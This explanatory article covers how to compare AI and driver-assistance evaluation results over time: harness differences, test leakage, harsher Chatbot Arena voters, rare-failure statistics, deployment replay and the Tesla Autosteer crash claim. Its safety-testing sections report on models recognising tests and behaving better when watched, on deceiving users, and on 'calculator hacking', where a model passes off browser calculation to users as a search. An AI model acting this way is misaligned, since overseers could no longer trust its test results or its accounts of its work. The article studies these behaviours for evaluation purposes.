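ARC-AGI-3 is a test from the ARC Prize Foundation in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

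The adapter made a bigger difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure. Many reports compare it with the 7.8% scored by the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW acknowledged making this mistake in its coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large eightfold gain, but mixing the harnesses makes it look nearly thirteenfold.

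GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have scored well above 7.8% with the same help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes letting the model retain its reasoning and condense its conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are useful, for different purposes. The 99.9% score is more relevant to a developer who will use OpenAI's software with both features turned on, because the features are part of the deployed system. Measuring how much better Astra is than Sol requires scores for both models from the same harness.

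### Leaked questions and replaced judges

If questions or answers from a test become public, a later model may score higher because it saw them in training, without being more capable. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing programming problems whose solutions first appeared in December 2022 or later. This precaution weakens with each new version, since a later model may have trained on those solutions.

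One way to look for leakage is to leave out the public questions and see whether the score drops. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR recalculated horizons without them, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, and Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%.

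METR found little evidence that leakage caused this drop, although it looks like leakage. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The tasks involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much of the published 12 hours depends on tasks whose solutions are public.

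A similar problem arises if the airline uses a language model to mark its bot's answers and a newer, stricter model replaces that model in April. The airline may not notice the change if it accesses the judge under a general name instead of a specific snapshot. To check, it can have the new judge mark the saved answers from March. If the old judge accepted 400 of them and the new one accepts 385, three points of any later fall come from the change of judge.

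An even simpler approach is to score everything at the end with one judge. LMSYS, the research organisation behind Chatbot Arena, did this to label the difficulty of its users' prompts. One language model applied the same written criteria to every prompt from 2023 and 2024. It may still have mislabelled some prompts, but it should have made the same kinds of errors for both years.

### Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher

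Human judges also change, and nobody can have people judge today as they did in 2023. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. They see the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used these votes to test whether people's standards had risen.

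They kept only pairs of models that should not have changed, either dated snapshots or models with published weights. They excluded 23 names that a provider could have pointed at a newer model. This left 1,260,967 votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs. For each vote they modelled the chance of "both are bad" as

*α* + *β* × months since May 2023,

with a separate *α* for every pair. A pair of weak models has a high *α* and a pair of strong ones a low *α*, so *β* reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. It came to 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. The standard error was 0.18, and it would have been only 0.07 if the researchers had ignored events that affected all the votes in a given week.

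The raw votes show the same rise. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. "Both are bad" became more common for every pair from the first period to the second, and rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. In 2024 the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, and that share showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The share was less steady in 2023, when it fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, though there were far fewer votes then. The change in 2024 would have had little effect on a leaderboard that ranks models by wins, but it would have made a chart of how often people found the answers acceptable misleading.

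The researchers estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across the whole site, including new models, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so these figures alone would not show that AI had improved.

### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Voters reject both answers when neither meets their standard. Rejections can rise because voters raise their standard, because they look more closely and notice more faults, or because the answers get worse for reasons unrelated to the voters. The researchers counted the first two as people becoming "pickier" and tried to rule out the third by repeating the analysis on selected votes.

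| Possible explanation | Votes used | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| (Main estimate) | All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| People asked harder questions | Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Providers altered how they ran the models | Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| The voting page changed | All votes, compared only between one page change and the next | 1.03 |
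| Lenient voters left and harsh ones arrived | Voters seen over at least a month, each compared with themselves | 1.90 |
| Early voters were unusually lenient | Each voter's first recorded vote | 1.25 |

The trend remained clearly positive in every row. Comparing voters with themselves gives the strongest evidence that a changed audience doesn't explain the trend, which persists even when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart (2.30 points a month, from 11,642 votes). But the site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in an office.

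A change in prompts is harder to rule out as an explanation. The public log has no prompt text, only labels such as language, length and difficulty, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. When the researchers accounted for the labels, the trend hardly changed. Under their standard assumptions, unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. Under a looser assumption about how predictable votes are, unrecorded features that mattered as much as the recorded ones would cut the trend to 0.98.

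The size of the rise is also uncertain, much more so than its direction. The researchers convert 1.71 points a month into about 21 points a year, but few pairs lasted that long. Weighted by votes, the median pair was on the site for 2.1 months. Among pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The month-by-month estimates add up to 17.8 points over the 15 months, or about 1.2 a month.

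The study also bears on the GPT-4 dispute, in which sceptics suggested in 2023 that people who used ChatGPT more had begun to notice its limitations. On Chatbot Arena, voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. Seeing a strong model in the previous round made no difference, so if better AI raised people's standards, it did so gradually. A rise of one or two points a month can't explain a sudden wave of complaints within a week. Users also sometimes complain because a product has changed, as the Claude Code case showed.

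### Correcting ratings with frozen references

A frozen reference is a system that evaluators know has not changed and measure both before and after. They can use the change in its score to estimate how much of the fall in the airline's score came from something other than the change to the bot. If voters become harsher towards every model at about the same rate, evaluators can also use the trend for some models to correct the ratings of others.

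The researchers tested this on the 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Taking each model in turn, they:

1. set aside every pair that included the model;
2. used the remaining unchanged pairs to estimate how much more often people voted "both are bad" in each calendar month;
3. subtracted that month's figure from the votes on the model's own pairs;
4. measured what was left of the trend.

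Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in rejections, and a company watching any one of those 17 would have concluded that the model had got worse. The correction cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. After it, three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works well on average but can be inaccurate for a particular model. The correction for each model leaves out that model's own pairs so that its own votes don't help to set it.

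The airline could do the same with its reviewers. Suppose they accept 80% of the bot's answers in March and 74% in June, and their acceptance rate for a frozen model's answers to the same questions falls from 60% to 56%. Harsher marking would account for four of the six points, and the bot's decline for the other two. This assumes that the harsher marking lowers both systems' acceptance rates by the same number of points, which is less likely if the two make different kinds of mistake.

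The researchers suggest an even stricter reference, a set of saved questions with saved answers. On Arena, the models were fixed but people kept typing new prompts. If the airline shuffles saved March answers into June's batch and reviewers score them lower than they did in March, the cause has to be the reviewers or chance.

The correction removes any shift that affects all the models, so its success is not further proof that people became pickier. Harder prompts across the whole site would have produced the same result. The correction can also remove information the airline wants. If customers now expect more because other companies' bots have improved, a 74% acceptance rate accurately describes their satisfaction even if the bot hasn't changed. The researchers recommend publishing both the raw and corrected figures.

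The voters had also chosen to visit a website for comparing AI models, so an airline's customers might change their standards more slowly or not at all. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since.

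## Comparing safety before and after a release or a fix

Safety tests measure how often a system does something it should not, such as giving dangerous advice or deceiving users. Chance, prompts and graders affect these results just as they affect accuracy scores, but safety tests also have their own problems. The worst failures are rare, so a test may never produce one. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a customer. Developers tend to build safety tests from failures they already know about, which can make a fix look more general than it is.

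### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the airline worries that its bot will show one passenger another passenger's booking. It runs 300 varied conversations that might provoke this and finds no leak. If the bot leaks in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the airline can rule out any *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

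*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Zero leaks in 300 conversations is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. If the bot handles 20,000 such conversations a month, it could still be leaking 200 bookings.

Seeing no failures after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked if failures were already rare. If the March bot leaked three times in 300 conversations and the repaired bot never did in 300, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.25. The March bot would have had to leak at least six times for the improvement to be significant. When failures are rarer, the number of conversations needed quickly becomes impractical. To show that a fix halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the airline would need about 470,000 conversations with each version. Testing only whether the bot got no worse also takes thousands of conversations if the non-inferiority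 margin is small enough to matter for leaks.

The 3/*n* limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. Testers usually pick hard cases, so the failure rate in a safety test is often far higher than in ordinary use, and neither rate is a substitute for the other.

### Tests built from the old version's failures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August 2025 and 3 October versions of GPT-5 on a new set of safety tests. OpenAI ran the August version on the new tests instead of quoting its old scores, so a change of test can't explain the differences in scores. The share of acceptable replies rose from 65.3% to 70.6% for threatening harassment and from 78.5% to 91.0% for sexual exploitation, but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremism.

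But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours a newer model. Suppose two versions of the airline's bot each mishandle 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If the airline builds its test from requests that the March bot always gets wrong, the March bot scores zero and the June bot scores about 90%, although customers would find them equally reliable. A test built from June's failures would show the reverse. The airline could avoid this by sampling customers' requests at random, or by using equal numbers of each version's failures.

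OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports a much larger gain. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automated grader found that the new GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. Chance can't explain a gap that wide. But OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the 27% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled most conversations with distressed users.

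A gain like this can also come partly from training to the test. If the guidelines that define a good reply in the test also shaped the training, the model may have learned what the grader rewards more thoroughly than it learned to help people in distress. To check for this, a developer can hold out some of the known failures before starting on the fix, then compare the gain on those with the gain on the rest.

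### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. It confounds a before-and-after comparison if the new version recognises tests more often than the old one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model deceives its user in 10% of conversations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, it deceives in 8.2% of all tests. If a new version has the same two rates but recognises 70% of the tests, that figure falls to 3.7%. The developer could report that it had cut deception by more than half, even though the new version deceived users as often as the old one.

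Different ways of measuring a model's awareness of being tested can disagree. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When testers asked the models afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% of cases. Counting only these mentions would have suggested that awareness had fallen. Asking afterwards, however, does not show whether the model recognised the test while it was answering.

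*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement between measures in open models. Only one of the 15 correlations between its measures was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits. A developer who reports that awareness "did not increase" therefore has to say which measure they used.

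Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used three measures on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend), and for any reasoning about oversight, which the researchers call metagaming.

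| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The 5.38% for real use came partly from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model therefore doesn't need much insight to spot a test that looks nothing like real use.

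These figures show how often GPT-5.2 could identify a test, or reasoned about one, but not how much this changed its behaviour. Comparing the conversations it recognised as tests with those it didn't would not isolate that effect, because the most artificial scenarios may also tempt a model most, or least. A better experiment keeps the scenario the same and changes whether the model recognises it as a test. Researchers can do this by "steering", or altering the numbers inside the model that represent an idea such as "this is a test" while it writes its reply.

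*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* checks this technique on a model that researchers had trained to write a certain kind of programming note only during tests. Steering the model towards believing that it was in real use made it write these notes less often. In work by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, which the paper cites, steering changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. Testers therefore can't correct every score by assuming that awareness makes a model look a little safer than it is.

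### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 was less safe than its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug use. It judged 63 of GPT-5's replies (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) to be harmful.

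If the two sets of replies were independent, *z* would be 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the change would run from 3 points better to 22 points worse. CCDH gave both models the same prompts, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive. In that comparison, the 11 extra harmful replies would be significant only if the two models' replies received different verdicts on 31 or fewer of the 120 prompts.

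An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is another reason for caution. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes 60 prompts on the same subjects, each sent 20 times, and its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* identifies the model tested as GPT-4o.

| CCDH test | Model | Prompts | Replies | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | GPT-4o | 60 | 1,200 | 53% |
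| Later test | GPT-4o | 120 | 120 | 43% |
| Later test | GPT-5 | 120 | 120 | 53% |

GPT-4o's results in the two tests differ by as much as the two models do in the later test. Different prompts could explain that, since the earlier test's 1,200 replies came from only 60 prompts and so provide less evidence than 1,200 independent replies would. The later test is still the fairer comparison of the two models, but the earlier one shows that a ten-point gap is not unusual for this kind of measurement.

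OpenAI had also changed its policy on refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", which aim to help as much as is safe. GPT-5 therefore partially answers some requests that GPT-4o would have refused, often with warnings. CCDH regards a warning beside risky content as a token gesture, so it could judge GPT-5 more harshly because of the new policy, even where OpenAI would consider the reply safe.

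OpenAI says that safe-completions improved both safety and helpfulness. It compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, another earlier model, using its own prompts and scoring, so its claim and CCDH's finding can both be true. To settle the disagreement, graders who don't know which model wrote each reply would have to review the GPT-4o and GPT-5 replies and record separately whether each one contained usable dangerous detail and whether it included a warning.

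CCDH found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, and GPT-4o in 9%. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its meaning is less clear, because a model that ends almost every reply with an offer of further help would score close to 99% on any subject. Running harmless prompts alongside the dangerous ones would show whether GPT-5 does this regardless of subject. If it does, the behavior could still be harmful in a conversation about self-harm, but it would need a different fix.

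The name "GPT-5" also covered more than one version. The October version did better than the August version on most categories above, so a result for GPT-5 should include the test date. A later rise in such scores might also be deliberate. Quinn quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company planned to relax restrictions it had introduced to protect users' mental health.

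### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asks chatbots about false claims circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated these claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

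NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) allows a comparison with the month before the second audit. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| Result | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Neither | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| "Fail rate" (first two rows added) | 49% | 25% | 35% |
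| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 21% | 35% |

The average fail rate in NewsGuard (2025) fell from 49% to 35% under the July report's definition, which counts false claims and non-responses together, although the press release said it had doubled. The systems repeated falsehoods nearly twice as often, but they also gave more answers that were neither false nor missing. Which change matters more depends on whether someone is worried about propaganda or wants a correct answer.

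NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search, which chatbots adopted during the year. Search lets a chatbot answer questions about recent events, but also exposes it to sites that spread falsehoods. This explanation is plausible. If the chatbots handled the questions they used to answer exactly as before, they repeated the false claim in 17 of every 31 questions they used to decline. They could well make errors that often on recent, contested claims with little reliable coverage.

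The audits can't confirm this cause, because the models and the questions changed too. The test claims in the June 2025 report from NewsGuard (2025) came from that month's news, including the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. The fail rate was 40% in June and 25% in July. The number of chatbots fell from eleven to ten between July and August, but removing one could not by itself raise the rate of false claims from 20% to 35%. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 instead of August 2025 would have shown a rise of two points, not 17. All the chatbots in an audit answer questions about the same few news stories, so one difficult story can raise the month's average.

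Reusing the August 2024 questions in 2025 would not have solved the problem, because fact-checkers would have had a year to debunk those claims. NewsGuard could instead isolate the effect of web search by asking each month's questions twice, once with search on and once with it off. It could also average several months before and after the change to reduce the effect of unusually hard or easy news.

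### The model and the product around it

Some safety tests use a model's API, and others use the public app, which may add a system prompt, age checks and filters. The earlier CCDH test used the API, so its 53% is not an estimate of the rate in the ChatGPT app. When Anthropic tested OpenAI models through OpenAI's API, it warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT. The two companies had also relaxed some of the API's filters for the test.

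In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) made 420 attempts to obtain harmful content from seven systems, about 60 for each. ChatGPT produced it in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% through the app. The researchers could not tell how much of this gap came from the app's filters and how much from the models, because the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5.

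The extra layer did not help everywhere. Gemini produced harmful content in 62% of attempts through the API and 67% through the app, a difference that chance could easily explain. Meta AI had no public API to compare, but its app failed in only 5% of attempts, and it uses a filter that blocks requests before the model can answer.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. If the airline adds a filter in May, a test that bypasses the filter will show no change even though customers are safer. If the airline removes the filter, the same test will miss the regression. A test of the whole product will detect both changes, but it won't show whether the model would be safe without the filter, which matters to other companies that build on the same model. To separate the filter's effect from the model's, a tester has to test the same model version with the filter on and with it off.

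### Replaying recorded conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make safety tests resemble real use by building them from recorded conversations. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The model awaiting release then wrote the next reply. A grader with instructions fixed in advance counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

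GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.12% versus 5.38%), and it reasoned about oversight in 0.076% of replayed conversations and 0.12% of real ones. Replaying conversations therefore removes much of the advantage that a newer model could get from recognising tests.

Replay also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 and the existing tests in 7. This result is promising, but the sample is small.

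Replay did less well at forecasting exact rates. The preregistered hypothesis was that it would beat a guess of no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay's estimate was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower on the chosen measure (*p* = 0.66). Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 result makes replay look better than it is, because a guess of no change is bound to do badly when a rate has changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change much.

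The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this gap appeared even when the researchers compared GPT-5.4's replies in replay with its own live replies. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. Comparing an old model's live rate with a new model's replayed rate could therefore make the new model look much safer than it is. It is fairer to replay the same conversations through both models.

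Williams and colleagues found that in a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour in live use varied more within the life of one model than between that model and the next. Some of that variation reflects changes to the product, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each release. A company that compares the week before a launch with the week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

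Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI used another model to imitate tool responses in about 120,000 recorded sessions of its employees using a coding agent. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the matching version of the code and a database of past tool responses, the simulated sessions were hard to tell from real ones. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these resources. The paper also reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories in a replay before its release.

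Random samples of real use can still miss rare disasters. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even a million replies without a failure wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 3 in a million. Tests designed to provoke rare failures are therefore still needed, although models more easily recognise them as tests.

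The sample also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. People may use a more capable model for different tasks, which old conversations can't represent.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Replaying these conversations identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An outside auditor could use WildChat to notice a large change in a common kind of misbehaviour, but not to verify a company's claim that a release made a small improvement.

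## Accident rates before and after a software change

Once a system is in use on public roads, its safety record consists of events that nobody arranged, such as crashes and traffic citations. Raw counts of these events say little, because a fleet that drives twice as far has twice as many chances to crash. Analysts therefore divide the count by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened:

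rate = events / exposure.

Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in spring, gets a software update, and has 15 crashes in autumn (these figures are invented). If it drove 10 million miles in spring and 20 million in autumn, its rate fell from 1.0 to 0.75 crashes per million miles. If it drove 10 million miles in both seasons, its rate rose from 1.0 to 1.5. In the first case, if half of the spring mileage records were lost, the spring rate would come out at 2.0, and the update would seem to have cut the crash rate by more than 60%. Crashes tend to leave a record, but mileage records are easily lost, which makes a system look more dangerous in the period they cover.

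### The 40% claim about Autosteer

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, investigated 43,781 Teslas and found no defect. In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) also said that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed had dropped "by almost 40 percent" after Autosteer was installed. The report's chart shows about 1.3 of these crashes per million miles before and 0.8 after.

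NHTSA did not publish the counts behind the chart. Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, sued when the agency didn't provide them, and received them in November 2018, 641 days after its request. The company published the results in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla seems to have supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. Where the two readings were the same, the mileage at installation was known exactly. For most cars, they differed or at least one was missing. The table gives crashes divided by millions of miles, using NHTSA's counts.

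| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 / 42.0 = 0.76 | 64 / 52.8 = 1.21 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 / 22.7 = 1.59 | 45 / 63.2 = 0.71 |
| Only the one after | 14,260 | 15 / 0 | 46 / 78.4 = 0.59 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 / 0 | 32 / 41.5 = 0.77 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 / 64.8 = 1.33 | 192 / 235.9 = 0.81 |

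The last row reproduces NHTSA's result, a 39% fall. As the two rows above it show, part of the error was that NHTSA counted 18 pre-Autosteer crashes in cars for which it counted no pre-Autosteer miles. Without those crashes, the earlier rate drops from 1.33 to 1.05.

The 8,881 cars with a gap are a bigger problem. Between their two readings they drove about 58 million miles, 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted for them before installation. Some of those miles came before Autosteer and some after, but NHTSA left them all out. The group had 81 crashes, and whether its crash rate rose or fell depends on how the missing miles are split. If they all came before Autosteer, the earlier rate would be 0.44 and the crash rate would have risen by about 60%. If they all came after, the later rate would be 0.37 and the crash rate would have fallen by 77%.

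Quality Control Systems found that the gap was concentrated in cars with the fewest recorded miles before installation, which suggests that many of the missing miles were driven before then. If half of them were, the earlier rate for all 43,781 cars becomes 0.91, the later one becomes 0.72, and the fall shrinks to 21%. The rest of the fall would disappear if the 14,260 cars in the third row had driven an average of about 1,700 miles before getting Autosteer, but nobody outside Tesla knows how far they had driven.

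NHTSA reported that about a third of the cars had been driven before installation. Quality Control Systems Corp. counted 28,904 cars with evidence of earlier driving, or two thirds, and found that NHTSA had included the earlier miles for only about half of them.

### Why the 59% rise does not show harm

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row have complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, and much of the 2019 coverage compared this increase with NHTSA's 40%.

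The estimated rise is based on 96 crashes, 32 in one period and 64 in the other. The standard error of the logarithm of a ratio of two rates is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the two crash counts. Here this gives a 95% interval from a 4% rise to a rise of about 140%. The interval only just excludes no change, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the rise is very uncertain.

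The way cars were selected for the data is a more serious problem. NHTSA asked only about cars that had Autopilot, so the records omit cars wrecked before Autosteer became available, along with their crashes, but include cars wrecked afterwards. This makes the earlier period look safer than it was. Of the 86 cars that crashed before installation, 83 went on to drive more miles with Autosteer, as one would expect if the records left out cars wrecked before then.

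Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model to these cars, treating each car's miles before and after installation as two separate stretches of driving. After allowing for mileage, the odds of a crash were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer installed (95% interval 1.57 to 3.8). But longer stretches had lower odds of a crash, the opposite of what one would expect. This could be because a crash takes the car off the road and so shortens the stretch, or because the data are wrong. The company said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. It doubted that Tesla could have known about every airbag crash, since a car wrecked at high speed in a rural area may be unable to transmit data.

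Quality Control Systems had a good case that the 40% figure was unsupported. Its case for the opposite conclusion was much weaker, and the firm did not argue strongly for it.

### NHTSA's and Tesla's responses

NHTSA had already backed away somewhat from its comparison. According to Claims Journal, the agency called it "cursory" in May 2018 and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective or whether Autosteer was on when the crashes happened. After the reanalysis appeared in February 2019, NHTSA said it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, called the original figure a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone had intended.

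Tesla had cited the 40% figure publicly, including after a driver died in California with Autopilot engaged. It replied to the reanalysis that the data represented only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by then. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about Tesla's 2019 software, but it applies equally to the 40% figure, which came from the same data.

### What complete mileage would not settle

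Even a perfect odometer record would leave several other explanations for a change in the crash rate.

Tesla's cars changed in other ways at around the same time. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, points to automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning. Tesla switched these on before Autosteer, but some of the "before" miles are older still and had neither. Insurance researchers estimate that emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by 40%, so the earlier rate would be higher for a reason unrelated to steering. This bias flatters Autosteer, while the missing wrecks count against it, and nobody knows which is larger. Tesla also kept updating the software after releasing Autopilot in October 2015, adding features such as braking for stationary objects. (The large update of September 2016 can't have affected the figures, because the data end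 that July.)

The cars and drivers also differed. A third of the fleet, the cars with neither reading, contributed no miles to the "before" side. Their owners had probably bought later, and may have lived in different places and driven on different roads. For the older cars, "after" covers only about nine months, including a single winter, and their owners had had more time to get used to the car.

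Finally, drivers decide when to switch Autosteer on. NHTSA's figures covered all miles after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on, so they don't isolate crashes that happened while it was steering. Counting only the miles with it on introduces a different bias. Tesla's figures for late 2018, reported by Claims Journal, were one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.6 million without it. But the owner's manual says that Autosteer is for highways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and that cars crash 0.3 times per million miles on highways and 0.9 times on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 45% of other miles are on highways, the two rates are one crash per 2.8 million miles and one per 1.6 million. In this invented example, the difference in road type alone produces nearly all of Tesla's gap.

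NHTSA could have compared the Teslas in its analysis with cars of the same models and years that never had Autopilot. Insurance researchers at the Highway Loss Data Institute studied the effect of enabling Autopilot on the Model S and found a much smaller benefit than 40%. Quality Control Systems Corp. reports that collision claims were 13% lower and that claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property did not change significantly.

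### When a fix follows a bad month

Companies usually release a safety fix because something has just gone wrong, so regression to the mean (extreme results are usually followed by more average ones) tends to make the fix look successful.

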